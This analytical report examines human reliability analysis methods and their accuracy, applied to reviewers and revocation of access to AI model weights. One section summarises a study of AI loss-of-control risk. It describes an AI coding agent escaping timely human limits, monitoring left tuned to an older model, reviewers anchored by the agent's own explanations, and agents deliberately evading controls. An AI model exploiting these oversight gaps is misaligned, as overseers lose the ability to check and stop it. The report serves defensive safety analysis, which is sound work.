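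The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people apply the word "error" afterwards, once they know how things turned out. French and colleagues make a similar point, which they credit to Hollnagel, that an action one person finds perfectly reasonable may look like a failure to another. Their example is the accident at Three Mile Island, where they say the operators behaved sensibly given what they believed was happening. NEA's experts cite the same accident as an example of an "error of commission", because the operators shut off a flow of emergency cooling water. The count of errors therefore depends on who does the counting, even for the best-studied accident in the American nuclear industry.

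The best reply is to define the failure in advance and without reference to blame. For example, an assessor can check whether someone can still read the weights a day after their contract ended without knowing what the administrator was thinking or whether anyone stole anything. This approach works well for revocation and for much of configuration.

Estimating an error rate works less well for approvals, because whether a request fits the requester's project is a matter of judgement. If one auditor finds 5 improper approvals out of 500 and a stricter one finds 15 in the same set, the error rate is either 1% or 3%. The company can reduce the effect of hindsight by having auditors judge old requests without knowing what the requesters later did with their access. It would still have to choose a standard and keep to it, or the rate would change with the auditor. The term "human error" will probably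 remain in use despite these problems. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review of the field's move towards systems thinking, grants that the term's simplicity can be a blessing.

### Routine tasks and hard decisions

French and colleagues don't reject HRA altogether. They think it suits simple, repeated tasks in which the steps follow one another, and that people then use it for work of a very different kind, such as managing a crisis or setting strategy. To show where the limit lies, they sort decisions into four groups with a framework called Cynefin:

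- Known: people understand cause and effect and respond with a practised routine.
- Knowable: people understand cause and effect in general but have to gather facts about the case.
- Complex: so many causes interact that people can make sense of them only afterwards.
- Chaotic: events are so far outside experience that people have to act and see what happens.

They accept quantitative HRA for known and knowable decisions, see only hints of how it might work for complex ones, and rule it out for chaotic ones. In access control, revoking a permission on a set date is a known decision, and judging an ordinary request is mostly knowable. Deciding which outside organisations may use a new model with fewer filters, a week before a competitor's launch, looks complex. Decisions in the first hours after a model breaks out of its test environment could well be chaotic.

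Even for routine work, critics say, the methods tend to assume that people reason carefully, when most rely on intuition. For example, a reviewer may recognise a colleague's name and click "approve" without working through any written criteria.

Their conclusion depends on what the analysis is for. They call a use "summative" when people outside the company want the final number, for example to license a plant. A "formative" use helps people inside the company understand and improve their own system, and needs only a rough ranking of possible errors. They want readers to be cautious about summative results, and they expect most of the benefit to come from formative ones.

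A defender of HRA can accept nearly all of this and estimate error rates only for the routine steps. This is reasonable, but it leaves the company without an estimate for the decisions that could do the most harm. Later methods have not solved this problem. NEA's experts found only three methods that let analysts adjust an error probability for an organisation's safety culture (ATHEANA, the French method MERMOS, and NARA, a method derived from HEART for the nuclear industry), and some of the experts thought none of the three did so adequately.

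### When nobody makes an error

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents become inevitable as systems become more complex. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds that accidents often come from interactions between parts that are each working correctly. If they are right, an analyst can estimate the probability of every individual error correctly and still fail to predict an accident.

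French and colleagues show how an analysis can go wrong by assuming that barriers are independent. Seven independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten million. Real barriers are seldom independent, since the same tired or hurried people may weaken several at once, and people who trust one barrier take less care with another. Most of the HRA methods that NEA's experts reviewed address this part of the objection by letting the analyst raise the probability of a second failure after a first, often using THERP's equations, though CREAM has no such step.

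The case in which nobody makes an error is harder to answer. Suppose that each month a company lets ten more engineers skip the second approval, for good reasons, while nine earlier exceptions end. After two years, 24 more people can access the weights without a second approval. Every decision was sensible, so the reviewers' error rate is zero, but the safeguard is much weaker.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

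System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding problems of this kind, does not require a probability at any step. The analyst first identifies the losses that the company wants to prevent, such as theft of the weights, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe and works out scenarios that would make it so.

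Revoking access is one control action. STPA distinguishes four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A contractor leaves and can still read the weights |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | An engineer loses access while trying to shut down a misbehaving model |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The contractor's access ends a week after the contractor joins a competitor |
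| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A suspension lapses before the investigation is over |

An HRA analyst would probably include missed and late revocations. The analyst could more easily overlook a case where an engineer loses access in an emergency, because the administrator who removed the permission may have followed the procedure perfectly.

### How sensible decisions can wear safeguards down

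In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based their model of a typical company on public documents and assumed it was fairly well protected, with hardware security keys, more than one person controlling access to sensitive resources, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review of the agent's code.

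Their STPA found dangers that can arise even when nothing breaks. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to shut down an instance of the agent, but the order comes after the agent has done harm because the company's decision procedure is slow or a warning is waiting in a queue. Speeding up the procedure would help more than making the safety team more careful.

The second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a way to find gaps in a system's published design. The researchers applied it to AI companies' safety frameworks and related documents. The documents describe controls such as access restrictions in some detail, but they don't specify who keeps the access policy up to date. They name someone who is allowed to widen a model's deployment early, but nobody who is allowed to narrow it again. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have people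 in these roles, since they need not publish everything they do.

The third method comes closest to the question of how safeguards erode. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how ordinary variation in several activities could combine into an accident. The researchers found four patterns:

- **Drift.** Permission exceptions pile up, staff delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to check in the same hours. Each change makes sense, but all of them respond to the same pressure for speed, so they weaken several safeguards together.
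- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **Saturation.** The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and programs judge its later work.
- **Anchoring.** The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

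Two of these patterns also apply to access to model weights. Exceptions to the access rules can pile up in the same way. A second approver who first reads the requester's justification may be anchored by it, as a code reviewer is by the agent's explanation. More time might not help, since the researchers expect even careful reviewers to be anchored.

The study describes how safeguards could erode but gives no evidence that they do. FRAM is meant for people who can observe the work, but the researchers had only published descriptions of it. They also used language models to suggest scenarios. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, which is a complaint critics often make about HRA. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it would miss an agent or employee who was deliberately evading the controls.

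To find out whether drift is happening, the researchers want companies to report measurements such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. They accept measurements like these but object to made-up probabilities. They also decline to rank their hazards, because doing so from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

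There are good reasons not to give loss of control a probability. There is no agreed way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. Revoking access, by contrast, has familiar steps. Permissions end all the time, and companies can check how many were still active afterwards. So it is reasonable to want a probability for missed revocations even if one for loss of control would be a guess.

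### Comparing two safeguards without numbers

A method can rank situations by how likely errors are without producing probabilities. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure* by combining HRA with STPA. They compare normal operation with operation during a cyberattack and during a long cyberattack, and rate conditions such as workload and fatigue in words. They conclude, for example, that tired staff are more likely to misconfigure access controls, and recommend confirmation prompts and automatic checks for access control changes. The framework has only been applied to an illustrative scenario, but its reasoning is sound within its limits. Because the task is the same in all three states and the conditions get worse, a company can be fairly sure when it needs the extra protection most.

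A company can also compare two safeguards without numbers if one does everything the other does. Automatic expiry ends a permission whether or not anyone reads the reminder email, so it protects against forgotten revocations better than the email does. But STPA would also show that automatic expiry could lock an engineer out during an emergency, and the company would then have to weigh a common, small problem against a rare, large one. It can't do that without some idea of how often each happens.

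Words also fail when two safeguards protect against different errors. Suppose a company can afford only one of two improvements. A second reviewer would bring wrong approvals down from "high" to "medium", and a weekly check of leavers would bring missed revocations down from "medium" to "low". Each year there are 20 improper requests and 400 permissions that should end. Assume that both kinds of error do equal harm, that "medium" means 1% and that "low" means 0.1%. The choice then depends on what "high" means:

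| Meaning of "high" | Wrong approvals prevented per year | Missed revocations prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.8 | 400 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 3.6 |
| 50% | 20 × (0.50 − 0.01) = 9.8 | 400 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 3.6 |

The company should choose the weekly check if "high" means 5% and the second reviewer if it means 50%. It can't tell which to choose without a number, but a very rough one is enough. Twenty or thirty test requests would show whether its reviewer approves about one improper request in twenty or about one in two.

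## The case for measuring error rates and using predictions only to rank risks

Some people who work with HRA accept much of this criticism but want to keep the methods. They would have a company count its errors wherever it can and use predictions mainly to decide which step to look at first. Some are researchers who want to rebuild HRA on collected data. Others are practitioners who think studying the task is more useful than the resulting estimate.

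An engineer who needs the failure rate of a valve begins with an estimate and revises it as maintenance records come in. Hallbert and Kolaczkowski (2007), in *The Employment of Empirical Data and Bayesian Methods in Human Reliability Analysis*, examined for the NRC whether the same approach was feasible for people. A few years later, Groth, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities* that it was still rare. They see no conceptual difference between equipment failure and human error, since both probabilities express how likely a response is to fall short of a requirement. The method only requires that someone can count the errors and that the conditions are comparable, though critics who dislike treating people as components would object. Groth and colleagues also reject using only observed frequencies, because no single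 source of data can supply those frequencies.

The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), written for managers and risk analysts in the energy industry, warns that over time people come to mistake an estimate for the true risk, even if everyone involved knew its limits at first. A reviewer's estimated error rate of 0.84% could stay on a company's slides long after people had forgotten the workload assumptions behind it. According to the guidance, the real value of an HRA is the understanding it gives of the task.

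Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, gives reasons to side with both groups. His Norwegian research centre runs a simulated nuclear control room, and he found descriptions of where crews had difficulty more useful than counts of their failures. But he thinks analysts will always need HRA to extrapolate from the situations they have measured to the one they want to assess.

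### Counting errors in access control

A company can measure its reviewers' error rate by seeding, which means writing improper requests and slipping them into the normal queue. Because it knows how many test requests it sent, it knows how many chances reviewers had to make an error. The software should block any access that a reviewer grants in response to a test request. Many companies already test staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails.

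An audit of past grants costs less, but it measures the share of grants that were improper rather than the share of improper requests that were granted. Suppose that a company granted 400 requests last year and an auditor finds that two of them, or 0.5%, were improper. If the reviewer also refused 18 improper requests that year, the reviewer approved two of 20, or 10%. Anyone who compares the 0.5% with a predicted error rate per improper request will underestimate the reviewer's error rate by a factor of 20. Auditors also make mistakes, and one who misjudges one grant in 200 would report about two improper grants in 400 even if every grant was proper.

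For revocations, a company can measure the time from when the reason for access ended to when someone removed the permission. Averaging only the completed removals gives too short a time, because it leaves out the worst cases, the permissions that nobody has removed yet. A safer method is to list every permission that was due for removal and count those still active after the deadline.

HRA helps to decide where to spend this effort, because the company can first test the steps that look weakest in the analysis.

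### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that a reviewer refuses all of n test requests. The error rate could still be above zero, since a careless reviewer sometimes has a good run. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct refusals is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

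p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, credited to Hanley, to surgeons who have never had a certain complication. The paper applies it when n is above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

The table shows what this means for two of the steps, with 400 permissions due to end and 20 improper requests each year.

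| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials | Time to collect them from revocations | Time to collect them from real improper requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 4 weeks | 18 months |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 months | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 years | 150 years |

These numbers are optimistic because they apply only if no errors occur. If one does, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials. Even a good reviewer will often fail the test. Someone whose true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a mistake.

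Showing that an error rate is high takes far fewer trials than showing that it is low. If a reviewer's rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 30 tests would be 3%, and the chance of at least two would be about 1 in 2,000. The same is true of simulator studies. When all 14 crews succeeded at a task, Bye's team could not tell a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, but several failures were strong evidence that the task was hard.

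### Estimating a rate from two errors

When an audit finds a few errors, Bayesian updating gives both an estimate and a range. The analyst describes what is known about the error rate before the audit as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then combines it with the results. For error rates the usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). It makes the arithmetic easy. After x errors in n occasions, the new parameters are:

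α_new = α + x

β_new = β + n − x

α works like a count of errors already seen, and α + β works like a count of occasions. An analyst who knows nothing in advance can use the Jeffreys prior, which sets α and β to 0.5 each, equivalent to having seen half an error on one occasion.

For the audit that found two wrong grants in 400, α becomes 2.5 and β becomes 398.5. The mean is 2.5/401, or 0.0062, slightly above the observed 0.005. The rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.001 and 0.016. If the company makes another 400 grants next year, it should expect two or three wrong ones, but the long-run average per 400 grants could be from less than one to about six. This estimate is precise enough to plan an audit, but not to tell whether the error rate has fallen since last year, when the audit found four wrong grants.

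### Using a prediction as the starting point

The Jeffreys prior does not use HRA predictions. Groth and colleagues instead set α to 0.5 and choose β so that the mean equals the error rate predicted by an HRA method. A prediction of 0.0084 then counts the same as observing half an error in about 60 occasions, and a prediction of 0.056 the same as half an error in about 9.

Those were the estimates of the two analysts who applied HEART to the same reviewer and chose different task types. Suppose the company now sends that reviewer 40 improper test requests and the reviewer approves two, or sends 200 and the reviewer approves ten. The estimates change as follows:

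| Starting point | Before testing | After 2 errors in 40 | After 10 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEART, following procedures | 0.0084 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HEART, routine work | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.052 |

The analysts' initial estimates differ by a factor of 6.7. After 40 tests they differ by a factor of 2, and after 200 by about 1.2, so by then the choice of task type hardly matters.

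This works badly when the prediction is very low. A predicted rate of 0.0001 counts as half an error in 5,000 occasions, so after two errors in 40 tests the new estimate would be only 0.0005, even though the reviewer had just approved one in twenty improper requests. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can hardly change this kind of prior when errors are rare, and they suggest comparing it with less rigid priors. An analyst can also first calculate how likely the results would be if the prediction were right. Here the chance of two or more errors would be less than 1 in 100,000, which is reason enough to discard the prediction.

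The same problem weakens some of their evidence. In their case study, SPAR-H predicted a failure rate of 0.001 for one simulated emergency, all four crews succeeded, and the estimate fell only to 0.00099. They count this as agreement between the method and the data, but four successes would have left the estimate almost unchanged whether the true rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. An emergency with a predicted rate of 0.167 was more informative, because one of the four crews failed and the estimate rose to 0.214.

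### How a measured rate can mislead

Reviewers who recognise a test will be more careful with it. American airports have had this problem with covert tests, in which people try to carry weapons past the screeners. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, and TSA officials suspected that the earlier ones had not stayed secret. GAO found that by 2019 a separate TSA testing team was choosing airports at random and barring its testers from returning to the same airport too soon. The team ran 280 tests of one scenario. If the screeners had caught everything, that would have been enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1%. An AI company could have outsiders write the requests and send them from many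 real accounts, but a test request will stand out if only a dozen people ever ask for access to the weights.

Frequent tests can also change how reviewers work. TSA projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners attentive. A company that adds 200 test requests to 20 real improper ones makes improper requests eleven times as common, and its reviewers will probably look harder for them. This added attention is a good reason to run the tests, but the measured error rate applies only while the tests continue.

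Improper requests made up for a test may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose 80% of real improper requests are obvious, and reviewers approve 1% of those. The other 20% look plausible, for example because the requester left the project last week, and reviewers approve 20% of those. The real error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, but a company that tests only with obvious requests would measure 1%. Companies should base their tests on improper requests that audits have found, and report error rates for obvious and plausible requests separately.

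A single error rate can also hide differences between reviewers. If nine reviewers approve 1% of improper requests and a tenth approves 41%, the average is 5%. After 400 tests, the company might estimate that the rate is between 3% and 7.5%, but no reviewer's own rate falls in that range. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), who study data from control-room simulators, warn that pooling results from different people can make analysts overconfident. Their model estimates the average and how much error rates vary between crews and between situations.

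Some failures are too rare for an audit to find reliably. If one grant in 10,000 exposes the weights, an audit of 400 grants has a 4% chance of including such a case. Conditions can also change before the company has enough data. At 50 test requests a month, 3,000 take five years, and by then the company will have replaced its reviewers, its software and several generations of models. Stress and distraction can also raise error rates sharply. The Energy Institute gives the example of a simple task that fails once in 10,000 attempts in a laboratory but might fail once in ten under those conditions. A company should therefore run some of its tests in the rush before a launch.

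Predictions can help a company choose which conditions to test. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, used a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA and invented data to find which data gaps made the final estimate most uncertain. When fewer than three entries supported a condition, the high end of the estimate could be five to ten times the low end. The results don't measure how real operators perform, but a company could use the same calculation to decide whether to run its next fifty tests on tired reviewers or new ones.

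### When a ranking is enough

HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, considers a qualitative approach to human failure sufficient for most industries and thinks a quantitative one may suit some with major hazards. For a company that only has to decide which step to improve first, a ranking is often enough. Using the earlier predictions, it would expect 0.2 to 1.1 wrong approvals a year (20 improper requests at 0.0084 to 0.056 each) and 5.6 missed revocations (400 at 0.0139). If both do equal harm, revocation comes first unless its predicted rate is at least five times too high. But if a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, the expected wrong approvals are equivalent to 1.7 to 11 missed revocations a year. The predictions then no longer show which step to improve first, and the company would have to measure its reviewers' error rates.

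A company needs an absolute error rate when it relies on a person to reduce a risk by a stated amount. The Energy Institute quotes an international standard for automatic safety systems under which a plant may assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by up to a factor of ten. To assume more, the plant must design the whole chain, from sensor to operator to valve, to the standard. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for second approvers. Thirty tests without an error would support a claim of a tenfold reduction, and a claim of a hundredfold reduction would need 300.

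Testing alone cannot support the strictest claims. Suppose a company wants the yearly chance that a mistake exposes its weights to be below 1%, and such a mistake could happen on 1,000 occasions a year. The error rate per occasion would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and showing this would take 300,000 trials without an error. Three safeguards in a row would reach about the same combined rate if each failed less than once in 46 times, which about 140 error-free trials of each could show. The combined rate would be that low only if the safeguards failed independently.

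## Whether predicted error rates match observed performance

Few AI companies could send a reviewer 3,000 test requests, so they would have to rely partly on predictions for rare errors. Some researchers have checked such predictions by comparing several analysts' estimates for the same task, and others by comparing estimates with how often people actually failed. If two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more. But analysts who agree may all be wrong, so comparing their estimates can't confirm that any are accurate.

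### Fifteen teams analyse the same work

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first large comparison in the 1980s. Fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes analysed work on the systems that supply water to the steam generators of a German reactor (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008, *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*). One task was routine testing by written procedure, which is closer to revoking permissions than most tasks HRA researchers study.

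At first each team worked in its own way, and the organisers could not compare the results because the teams had divided the work differently and concentrated on different parts of it. The organisers then asked every team to analyse the same two failures, including leaving a valve open after the test, using THERP and SLIM, a method that turns experts' ratings of working conditions into probabilities. The estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organisers supplied one precisely defined failure with its complete analysis, so the teams only had to fill in the probability. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably, because the teams used different tables in the THERP handbook, or different rows of the same table.

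The two HEART analysts who got 0.0084 and 0.056 for the same reviewer likewise disagreed about which printed description fitted the job. The exercise suggests that a company can reduce such disagreement, but not eliminate it, by defining the failure exactly before anyone estimates it. For example, "the account still opens the weights folder 24 hours after the contract ends" leaves much less to interpret than "poor offboarding".

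Breaking the work into smaller steps helped less than one might expect, because the teams that used the smallest steps tended to overlook the most important errors. The organisers had no record of how often people actually made these errors, so they could show that the teams disagreed but not which was closest to the real rates. They also compared single figures without the uncertainty around each, so some disagreements may have been smaller than they looked.

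### Comparing estimates with known error rates

Zimolong compared predicted error rates with a measured one. He had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing job under twelve combinations of motivation, task load and information load, and counted an error when someone failed to shut a machine down in time for maintenance. The measured error rate was 0.029. SLIM's estimate was 0.037, and THERP's was 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier chosen for the conditions. All three estimates were within a factor of two of the measured rate.

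The judges did much worse at predicting which of the twelve conditions would cause the most errors. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They expected task load to matter most, but motivation and information load mattered more. An AI company in the same position would have a good estimate of its reviewers' average error rate but would spend money on the wrong remedy.

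Boring and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this experiment because the judges were not experts in the methods. Some of the "errors" may also have been deliberate, since people who delayed the shutdown could finish more parts. Access control has the same ambiguity when a reviewer skips a check to clear a queue.

Kirwan's test, published in 1996 and 1997, is the most favourable evidence for HRA. He chose 30 tasks from a database of human errors, nearly all with error rates observed in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced assessors, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the rates using THERP, HEART or JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear industry. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and the figure for the least accurate assessor was 60%.

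The 72% within a factor of ten doesn't show much skill by itself. If the true rates of the 30 tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 1, someone who always answered 0.03 would be within a factor of ten on two thirds of them. If the rates ran from 0.0001 to 1, someone who always answered 0.01 would be within that range on half. The better evidence is that about 77% of the assessors gave estimates that correlated with the recorded rates more closely than chance would explain, which nobody could do by repeating one number.

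The tasks were mostly like maintenance work, in which people apply skills and rules they already know. Kirwan left out problems that people have to reason through from scratch, so his results apply more to revoking an account than to judging an unusual request. Even for simple work, assessors were inconsistent when they used THERP or JHEDI for administrative tasks with low error rates, and when they used HEART for rule violations or chose among its generic task types.

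The assessors were also poor judges of their own accuracy, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident. This matters because a company that hires an analyst can usually judge the estimates only by the analyst's confidence. The Energy Institute warns that these methods can look straightforward but take significant expertise to apply credibly. Kirwan had screened his assessors for experience, so a security team using HEART for the first time will probably do worse.

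A little evidence comes from outside the nuclear industry. Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates and compared them with rates from a US Army safety database, which he adjusted because crews rarely report errors that lead to no incident. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the adjusted rates. Other researchers have since applied HEART to security incidents.

### What a factor of ten is worth

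If the estimated error rate of 0.0084 is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate is between 0.00084 and 0.084. A reviewer who receives 20 improper requests a year would then have between a 2% and an 83% chance of wrongly approving at least one, a range too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

An estimate this accurate can still be enough for a decision. When a wrong approval cost $1 million, the threshold for hiring a second reviewer was 0.001, and almost the whole range is above that. At $100,000 the threshold was 0.01, well inside the range, so the estimate was not enough to decide. In general, such an estimate is enough only if it is at least ten times higher or lower than the threshold. But in Kirwan's test, 28% of the estimates missed by more than a factor of ten. If half of those were too high and half too low, a company following this rule would choose wrongly up to about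 14% of the time.

Ranking two steps is harder in one respect, because both estimates can be wrong. The table shows how often the step with the higher estimated error rate would actually have the higher rate. It assumes that 72% of estimates are within a factor of ten, that estimation errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

| Ratio between the two estimates | Chance that the ranking is right |
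|---|---|
| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 33 | 88% |
| 100 | 94% |

The earlier predictions were 5.6 missed revocations a year and either 0.17 or 1.1 wrong approvals, depending on the HEART task type. Missed revocations were thus predicted to be 33 or 5 times as frequent as wrong approvals. If both failures did equal harm, a company that fixed revocation first would therefore be right about 88% of the time at the higher ratio and 70% at the lower. A wrong choice would matter little if the company went on to measure both steps.

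One analyst using one method might do better than this, because some errors cancel. An analyst who is too pessimistic about everything will overstate both error rates but may still rank them correctly. Later studies used reactor simulators to test directly whether analysts rank tasks correctly.

### Fourteen crews and thirteen teams of analysts

The largest test of HRA took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in a full-scale simulator of a reactor control room. The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), describes how fourteen licensed crews responded to simulated emergencies while thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail. The analysts' methods included HEART, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and CREAM. One team applied two methods, so there were fourteen sets of predictions.

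The organisers took care to keep the comparison blind. The crews did not know what emergencies to expect. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the people who assessed the predictions did not learn the crews' results until they had finished their review. All the analysts received the same detailed descriptions of the scenarios and definitions of failure.

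Each emergency had a standard version and a complicated one. In the first emergency, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Reactor water leaks into the steam side, and the crew has to find the damaged generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. In the second emergency, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it before the generators boil dry, it must start "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves and pumping cool water through the reactor.

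The table gives the results for most of the actions. Simulator problems reduced the number of usable runs in the second emergency to ten.

| Emergency | Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Burst tube | Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking, when its indicator shows it closed | 7 of 7 |
| Burst tube | The same, when the indicator shows it open | 0 of 7 |
| Burst tube | Find and isolate the damaged generator, with a steam line broken and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
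| Burst tube | The same, standard version | 1 of 14 |
| Burst tube | Depressurise the reactor quickly, with a pump problem as a distraction | 2 of 14 |
| Burst tube | The same, standard version | 1 of 14 |
| Burst tube | Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 |
| Lost water supply | Start bleed and feed before the generators dry out, with two false level readings | 7 of 10 |
| Lost water supply | The same, standard version | 0 of 10 |

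The analysts' estimates differed between methods by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the lost water supply, according to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a journal paper on this study and a later American one. These figures leave out the highest and lowest estimate for each action, so the full spread was wider.

The analysts may have agreed better on the second emergency because they had already seen how the crews performed in the first. The team using ATHEANA used what it had learned about the crews to adjust its analysis, and its second set of predictions closely matched the crews' performance. But the second emergency also involved only one main action, and several methods used the same THERP equations for part of it, which may also explain the better agreement.

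### The hardest actions looked too easy

Many teams underestimated the failure probability of actions that most crews failed. One team used ASEP, Swain's shorter version of THERP, and estimated a 0.025 probability of failing to notice the leaking valve behind a false indicator. All seven crews failed to notice it in time. If the estimate had been right, the chance of all seven failing would have been less than one in 100 billion. Another team combined ASEP with THERP and estimated a 0.02 probability of failing to find the damaged generator in the complicated version, where half the crews failed.

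In the complicated version, most crews had to work out what had happened for themselves, mainly from the rising water level in one generator, and half of them took too long. The emergency procedures would normally lead a crew to the right section when it saw radiation in the steam, but the radiation readings were missing. Both teams had assumed that crews following the procedures would have nothing left to diagnose.

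An analyst who studies access requests could easily make the same assumption, because a reviewer who follows a checklist seems to have little to work out unless the checklist depends on an outdated staff directory. In the earlier example, the outdated directory raised the overall error rate to 0.026. An analyst who recognised that situation but put the error rate in it at 0.02 instead of 0.5 would have calculated 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.002, which is 13 times too low.

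No method was consistently too high or too low. ASEP is meant to err on the side of caution, yet the team that gave 0.025 for the leaking valve also gave 0.312 for an action at which all seven crews succeeded. The second estimate is less clearly wrong, since seven crews with a 0.312 chance of failure would all succeed about 7% of the time. The NRC concluded that regulators should not assume a method will give a safe upper limit just because its developers meant it to. An AI company should be equally careful about using a simple method to dismiss some steps as low-risk and then studying only the rest.

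The analysts ranked the actions by difficulty slightly more accurately than they estimated the probabilities. Taken together, their analyses put the four hardest actions in the burst-tube emergency in the right order but did not clearly distinguish among the five easier ones. Individual analyses often got the order wrong. In the other emergency, the teams tended to rate a later chance to start bleed and feed as harder than the first, partly because of how they treated dependence, but the crews found the later one easier.

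In some analyses, all the estimates were within a factor of ten of each other, although every crew had failed at one action and none had failed at another. The NRC noted that analysts often wrote that one action was much harder than another, then gave both nearly the same probability of failure. Someone at the company could easily catch this mistake by listing the estimates from highest to lowest and asking the people who do the work whether the order makes sense.

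The qualitative analyses matched crew performance better than the numerical estimates did. Teams that looked for specific ways a crew might go wrong, as ATHEANA and the French method MERMOS require, often described difficulties that the crews then had, but their probabilities were not consistently more accurate. This supports practitioners who value HRA mainly for helping them understand a task.

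### Why fourteen successes show so little

For the easier actions, the study could hardly show whether the predictions were right. Even if the true failure rate were as high as 1 in 100, there would be an 87% chance that all fourteen crews succeeded.

The researchers used Bayesian updating to put bounds on the error rate. With the Jeffreys prior, fourteen successes and no errors give a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 14.5. Its mean is 0.5/15, or 0.033. The 5th percentile is about 0.0001 and the 95th is 0.13, so the bounds are about three orders of magnitude apart.

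The crews' results mostly determine the upper bound. If the failure rate were 0.13, all fourteen crews would succeed only about one time in seven. The lower bound depends much more on the prior, because successes alone cannot rule out an even lower rate. By contrast, when seven of ten crews failed, the upper bound was only about twice the lower one.

Nearly all the predictions for the easier burst-tube actions were inside these bounds, but the bounds were so wide that predictions of 0.0005 and 0.05 would both have passed. The study was therefore a very weak test of HRA for easy actions, though a severe one for difficult actions. Most access control tasks, such as removing an account or approving an obviously proper request, are easy.

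### Were the scenarios unfairly hard?

Defenders of HRA can point out that the crews faced unusual trouble. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the complicated scenarios as plausible but "rare in reality", with far more difficulties than analysts normally include in a risk assessment. The organisers wanted to see failures, so they set stricter deadlines than a plant's own risk assessment would. Many of the crews counted as failures took the right action a little later. All fourteen eventually isolated the damaged generator, and the seven that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed all started it in time to protect the reactor core. The crews were also smaller than usual, so the operator who was supposed to be watching the water levels had extra work.

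These points are a good reason not to apply the crews' failure rates to ordinary operations, but they are a weaker defence of the predictions. The analysts knew about the broken instruments and the deadlines, and were asked to estimate how likely a crew was to fail in exactly those circumstances. A risk assessment uses a separate probability for how often those circumstances arise. Some teams had a better defence, which was that they could not visit the simulator or talk to the operators, as they would have in a normal analysis.

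Much of an AI company's risk may come from unusual circumstances, as in the example of the out-of-date directory. The Halden analysts did worst in those situations.

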